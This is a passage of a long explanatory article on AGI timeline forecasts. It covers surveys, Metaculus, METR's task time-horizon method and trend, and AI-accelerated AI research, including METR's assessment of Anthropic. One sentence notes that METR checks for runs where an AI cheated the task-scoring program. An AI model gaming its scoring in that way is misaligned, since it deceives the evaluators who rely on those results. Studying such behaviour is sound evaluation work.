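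The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by about the same date, according to 80,000 Hours. The 2022 group used the Metaculus definition, which requires robotics, so part of the difference comes from the definition.

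LEAP's question depends on when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than their own estimate of when AGI will arrive. Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, the institute corrected its account of a different question after a critic objected. The corrected version is that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has followed a rapid scenario, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

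Metaculus lets people update their forecasts at any time. In 2020, its median date for general AI was about 50 years away. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, by February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

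During 2025, other forecasters also moved their estimates to later dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published forecasts of prominent researchers and finds that everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The Metaculus figure is from February, so it may not reflect much of this shift.

The LEAP experts' median is 17 years later than the Metaculus median, even though LEAP leaves out robotics. This is partly because LEAP sets a higher standard for office work. The forecasters also differ. Those on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks the people who answer this one are unusually interested in AI.

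In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This forecast is about a method and includes no date. A researcher could agree with the majority whether they expect a new method to succeed within five years or AGI to take a century. The result is therefore compatible with a median forecast of 2047, which leaves two decades for new ideas, but it counts against forecasts that rely only on more computing power.

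### Who answers, and what they know

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took their survey. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the survey's subject in advance. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans.

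So the survey was probably not dominated by enthusiasts, but a smaller bias is still possible. Similar response rates among junior and senior researchers do not show that those who expect HLMI early and those who expect it late were equally likely to respond. Because 85% of those contacted did not take part, even a modest difference between their views and the respondents' would matter. If the non-respondents would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047, the figure for everyone contacted would be 41.5% instead of 50%.

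A larger sample cannot remove the effects of a question's wording. Averaging many answers helps when people make different mistakes, because dates that are too early offset dates that are too late. But if the wording leads most people towards later dates, the average will be too late however many people answer.

AI researchers understand the technology, but publishing papers about an algorithm does not teach them to predict the progress of a whole field. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on near-term political and economic events, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

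Accurate short-range forecasts do not yet show whose long-range forecast is right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group of forecasters whose median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The group's predictions of 2025 AI test scores were about right. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the members who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive.

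People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff know more about what is coming, but they have also chosen to work at a company betting on rapid progress.

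### How quickly surveys go out of date

Grace and colleagues collected their survey responses in October 2023, and the journal version of their paper appeared two years later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the survey as the most recent large one, because AI Impacts had not yet published its December 2024 survey. By then the 2047 forecast was more than two years old. The forecast had changed by 13 years in the roughly fourteen months between the previous survey and this one.

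LEAP is faster and can ask the same people the same question again. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters used a ten-level scale to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, but the average rating rose by only 0.20 levels among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters, and about three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

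FutureSearch points out that forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now. By this reasoning, anyone who expects the next survey of researchers to give a date before 2047 should already be using an earlier date. How much earlier is hard to judge, and forecasters can't always guess the direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

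## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

Another way to forecast is to measure what AI can already do and extend the trend. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2023 GPT-4 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and by autumn 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a working week. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Extending the trend gives dates when AI could do tasks that take a person a month or a year, but forecasters disagree about how close such an AI would be to AGI.

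### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI spends. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

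The method starts with tasks of known length. METR's January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from looking up a fact to work that takes more than a day. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary mean would. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary mean is 75.

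A task must be one piece of work that people cannot easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

METR then runs the AI six times on each task and checks for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve:

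log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. A higher α means a more able AI, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% where the left side equals zero, which gives the time horizon:

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

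GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports that METR then estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The second figure is about two and a half doublings below the first, so β is about 0.57. With these values, the formula gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

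These percentages are averages over many tasks, and an AI with a two-hour horizon reliably completes some two-hour tasks and consistently fails at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

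### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

METR published its next major update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks, and others that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

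| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
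| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | None reported |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026. GPT-5's horizon is longer than the original 2 hours 17 minutes because METR had changed the set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Astra isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from Faisal, who gives no interval, and is based on the new tasks.

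### From a trend to a date

Forecasters can turn this trend into a date as Kurzweil did, by counting the doublings needed to reach a target:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

If the target is a task that takes one person a working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 167-fold from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is about 7.4 doublings. It has to grow 50-fold from Astra's 40 hours, or about 5.6 doublings.

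| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7.4 | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (January 2030) |

Both starting points give the same date at the faster rate, because the horizon grew at close to that rate between the two releases. At the slower rate, seven months of fast progress moved the date about five months earlier.

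As in Kurzweil's calculation, the doubling time matters more than the starting point. At the faster rate, the task horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 31 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours (the bottom of its interval), and in 18 months if it was 66 hours (the top). That twelvefold range changes the forecast by 13 months, while the choice between the two doubling times changes it by 25.

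### Too few long tasks

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the model could already do so much of the test that its limit was hard to see. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software-engineering tasks at least some of the time.

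METR acknowledged this problem in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Lee (2026) had suggested a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are also estimates.

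Paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so this weakness will probably remain. How much it matters depends on whether the errors change with the length of the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail would have needed longer than those who succeed. A consistent error in the times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

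None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them unusually quickly. METR would then be underestimating how long hard tasks take, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

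### The curve and the scale

The logistic curve is another possible source of error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics problems, describes the curve as a convenient way to summarise results. The curve does not explain how an AI's reasoning breaks down as problems get harder, so it may not hold for much longer tasks.

METR tested several alternative modelling assumptions in a March 2026 note. The logistic curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tend to make it too shallow. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Even these large corrections have little effect on a forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, lowering the horizon by 40% delays the forecast date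 by less than three months.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found a more basic problem with the scale. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

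The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest recent models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it into human time, and the rescaled scores followed METR's trend almost perfectly. So the steady rise in ability on these tasks seems real, but its conversion into hours is less reliable. The extrapolation to 2,000 hours depends on that conversion, and there could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, anywhere beyond the longest tasks tested.

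### Which success rate to use

A 50% success rate may seem a strange standard, since an employer would not keep a programmer who failed at half of the assigned work. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reaching any target at 80% takes two more doublings. This adds 7 months to a forecast at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

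Taken literally, GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. That is more than eight doublings below its 50% horizon, so requiring 99% success would delay the forecast date by 29 months at the faster rate. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It argues that the 99% horizon should follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same pace. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays the date by a fixed number of months.

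METR chose a 50% success rate because it can measure task length well at that level. The standard is reasonable when someone can easily check the result and try again, but poor for work in which a single undetected mistake would do serious harm.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have complete instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened before. Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, METR found that agents succeeded much less often when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. In November, models also did worse than people on METR's new tests of judgment.

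METR does not claim that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a professional's daily work. The people it times are new to each project, so they work at a pace closer to that of a new employee or a freelancer than that of someone who knows the system. An experienced employee might finish the same task much faster, and the AI's horizon would be shorter if measured against that employee's times.

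Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. According to Faisal's account of the article, the 80% horizon for real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates for the same models that were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

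The comparison is indirect because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models. He relied on estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other tests, into time horizons. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that AI fails for reasons unrelated to length. If more than a fifth of the requests that employees make are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no AI can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received.

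Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

If the horizon is shorter on real work but grows just as fast, the effect on forecasts is limited. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate. Slower growth on real work would matter much more, because every doubling would take longer. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the horizons differed greatly. Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months of data from one company is not much, but companies could settle whether growth is slower on real work by publishing the same figures regularly.

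Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between the time people needed and AI's success on tasks that involved understanding videos. AI fails at some puzzles about space and physical movement that people solve in seconds, yet it can do other work in minutes that would take people years. The method works for software because human time predicts AI's success well on software tasks.

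### Which horizon would amount to AGI

Even if the trend were measured perfectly, forecasters would still have to choose what task length counts as AGI, and they have not agreed on one. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to software tasks that take a person a month, which they expected AI to reach within five years. A year is another possible threshold. Someone who thinks that AGI must do whatever a person can do in a career might choose 80,000 hours. If the horizon starts at Astra's 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a month of work in spring 2027 and a career at about the end of 2029. With a seven-month doubling time, the dates are late 2027 and early 2033.

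None of these horizons would satisfy the definition of HLMI, which includes physical work. A year-long horizon on METR's tasks would not show that a system met LEAP's definition of AGI either. That definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work. Horizons are much better suited to forecasting milestones such as the automation of coding.

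*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using human performance as the threshold instead of a round number. Because people also fail at long tasks, it plots success rate against task length for both people and the AI. The horizon is the length at which the two curves cross, and the AI is more reliable than people on shorter tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027.

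The crossing point moves quickly because the two curves have similar slopes, so a small rise in one shifts it a long way. Small errors in the human curve can have the same effect. METR has generally put little weight on its human success rates. A contractor who abandons a long task may lack time or patience rather than ability, which would make people look less capable than they are.

### Whether growth is faster than exponential

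In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the forecast dates come earlier, and the horizon can become infinite by a finite date. For example, if the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 40 to 2,000 hours in 16 months, instead of 20 with a constant doubling time. It becomes infinite after 36 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

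An infinite horizon means that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. Steady exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so if such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. This speed-up is plausible because moving from one-hour to one-week tasks requires new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, while someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year one.

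The doubling times have also fallen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's later analysis gave 89 days since 2024.

But part of this acceleration comes from changes in the test. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, even though the models were the same. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found may also have contributed, since models passed through it quickly in 2023 and 2024. The 110-day doubling time reported in November is longer than 89 days, so it does not suggest that growth sped up again during 2026.

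METR compared different curves for the period from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because there was no sign of growth slowing and the early part of such a curve is almost no help in predicting where it will level off.

The faster-than-exponential curve in the AI 2027 scenario overestimated progress in its first year. A commenter replying to tdo pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly far short of four hours.

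Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from automatically checked results. They could increase this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

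The horizon data therefore fit an exponential with a doubling time of three to four months at least as well as any faster curve. The strongest reason to expect further acceleration is that AI now does part of the research that improves it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if this effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts that November, largely because of new estimates of the speed of AI research.

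## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

Most forecasts based on trends assume that progress continues at a steady rate. If AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, progress could instead keep getting faster.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a company uses its current AI for part of its research, such as writing code or analysing experiments. Its researchers then get more done and find better algorithms faster. The next AI arrives earlier and can do more of the research, so the one after it arrives even sooner. METR (2025) noted that in some economic models of this process, many years of progress happen within months, while other experts doubt that the effect would be so dramatic.

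Progress speeds up only if AI's ability to do research grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. A simple model makes this exact. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and let r be the number of times S doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Then:

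growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

Here k is a constant that sets the starting speed. If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates. If r equals 1, growth is steady, and if r is less than 1, it slows. The table shows how long each doubling of S takes if the first takes six months.

| Value of r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
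| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. If r is 0.5, progress would not stop in practice but would slow towards the rate that companies can sustain by hiring more people and buying more computers.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

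Today's AI does only some of the research, and the rest limits the overall speedup. If 80% of the work runs ten times faster and 20% runs at the old speed, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the whole job would run only five times faster.

This formula assumes that every project needs the same mixture of work as before. In practice, people do more of the tasks that have become faster. A researcher who can get code almost instantly might test five ideas instead of spending a week working out which one is best.

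METR (2026) allowed for this in a July note on Anthropic, whose engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. METR assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which people can partly replace one kind of work with another. Researchers' output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If researchers had kept the same mixture of work, their code output could not have doubled, because the other half of each project would have taken as long as before. So either researchers have changed how they work or much of the extra code is worth less. Some METR staff disagreed with the note's assumptions, and Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

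### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

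The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The right-hand column below applies that share to each of METR's estimates. For example, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7.

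| Estimate | Rate compared with the past | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

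METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025. Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without any feedback loop.

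Another possibility is that one unusually good model made the trend look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. This would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's main estimate.

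The evidence for AI's share is much harder to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, an analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

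Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. On the other hand, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. METR also contradicted Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

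METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. The company meets this threshold if it either observes or expects such acceleration. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

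### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains why in three steps.

First, effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If algorithms used to account for between half and two-thirds of the growth, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total growth to be twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it.

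Second, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as people's work. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple that rate.

Third, researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster. After several months at the higher pace, each new improvement takes more work. This raises Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed today to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

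The tenfold figure means each researcher does ten days of work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person.

The second step depends on how much experiments matter, and other assumptions about this give a very different answer. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculated that a fourfold speed-up of researchers would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. On that calculation, METR's results imply a speed-up of about four. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought at the time that the true figure for Anthropic was about 1.55. He added that if he believed in a fourfold speed-up, his median forecast for the automation of coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years.

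### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
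|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
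| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough for runaway progress | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 (median) |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. The fourth gives December if the staff's estimates are right, and July if AI was doing almost no research a year earlier. Several of these extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from the feedback loop, so their dates could be too late.

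The AI Futures Model simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Its first major milestone is an Automated Coder, which exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated the date of this milestone from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added another method, which extrapolates the growth in how much AI speeds up coding. This method measures the benefit as the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means no benefit. Going from twice as fast to three times as fast therefore doubles the benefit, from one to two. After automating coding, AI in the model gradually takes over choosing and interpreting experiments.

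Many quantities in the model are uncertain, so the group runs it many times with different values. For the November forecast, the group kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the typical simulation kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, and half of those kept reached SAR by February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date for SAR moved later, because fewer of the remaining simulations had very rapid growth.

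All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Why the earlier model was surprised

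In August, the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of the main candidate changes concerns coding that AI has nearly, but not fully, automated.

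The model's history makes this explanation plausible. When the AI Futures Project released it in December 2025, it predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The date moved in large part because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

A surprise this large also weakens the filtered forecast. If fewer than one simulation in 25 matches the observation, those that remain have unusual combinations of values. They are a good guide to 2027 if the model's structure is right and the group chose poor values. But the mismatch could also mean that the structure is wrong, in which case filtering selects simulations that match for the wrong reasons.

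The simple extrapolations do not depend on the full model, and most also give 2027. But several use data about Anthropic, so if its index or its staff's estimates exaggerate recent progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. If the all-developer estimate of 1.4 is closer to the truth, AI's part of the speed-up is about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so there would be much less reason to change forecasts.

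### Limits on the loop

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious limit. A company that gets ten times as much work from its researchers cannot run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. The growth equation can include this through a number α, the weight of research work as opposed to experiments:

growth rate of S = k × S^(α − 1/r)

If the two matter equally, α is one half, and growth accelerates only if r is greater than 2, instead of 1. If thought cannot replace experiments at all, extra work stops helping once every chip is in use.

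But good researchers learn more from each experiment, so AI with better research taste could partly make up for scarce chips. A company can also move computing power from its customers to its research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. According to Chan and Huamani, the limits METR looked for included computing power and data. This is significant evidence because METR saw the internal figures, but outsiders cannot examine it because Anthropic removed the analysis.

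Human review could become the next bottleneck. At Anthropic, engineers increasingly direct and check AI-written code. If directing and checking made up 20% of the original work and still took as long as before, researchers could work at most five times as fast, which is half of Cotra's estimate. A tenfold speed-up would require people to spend less than a tenth of the time the same work used to take them. Leaving most of the checking to AI might make this possible, but more mistakes could then get through.

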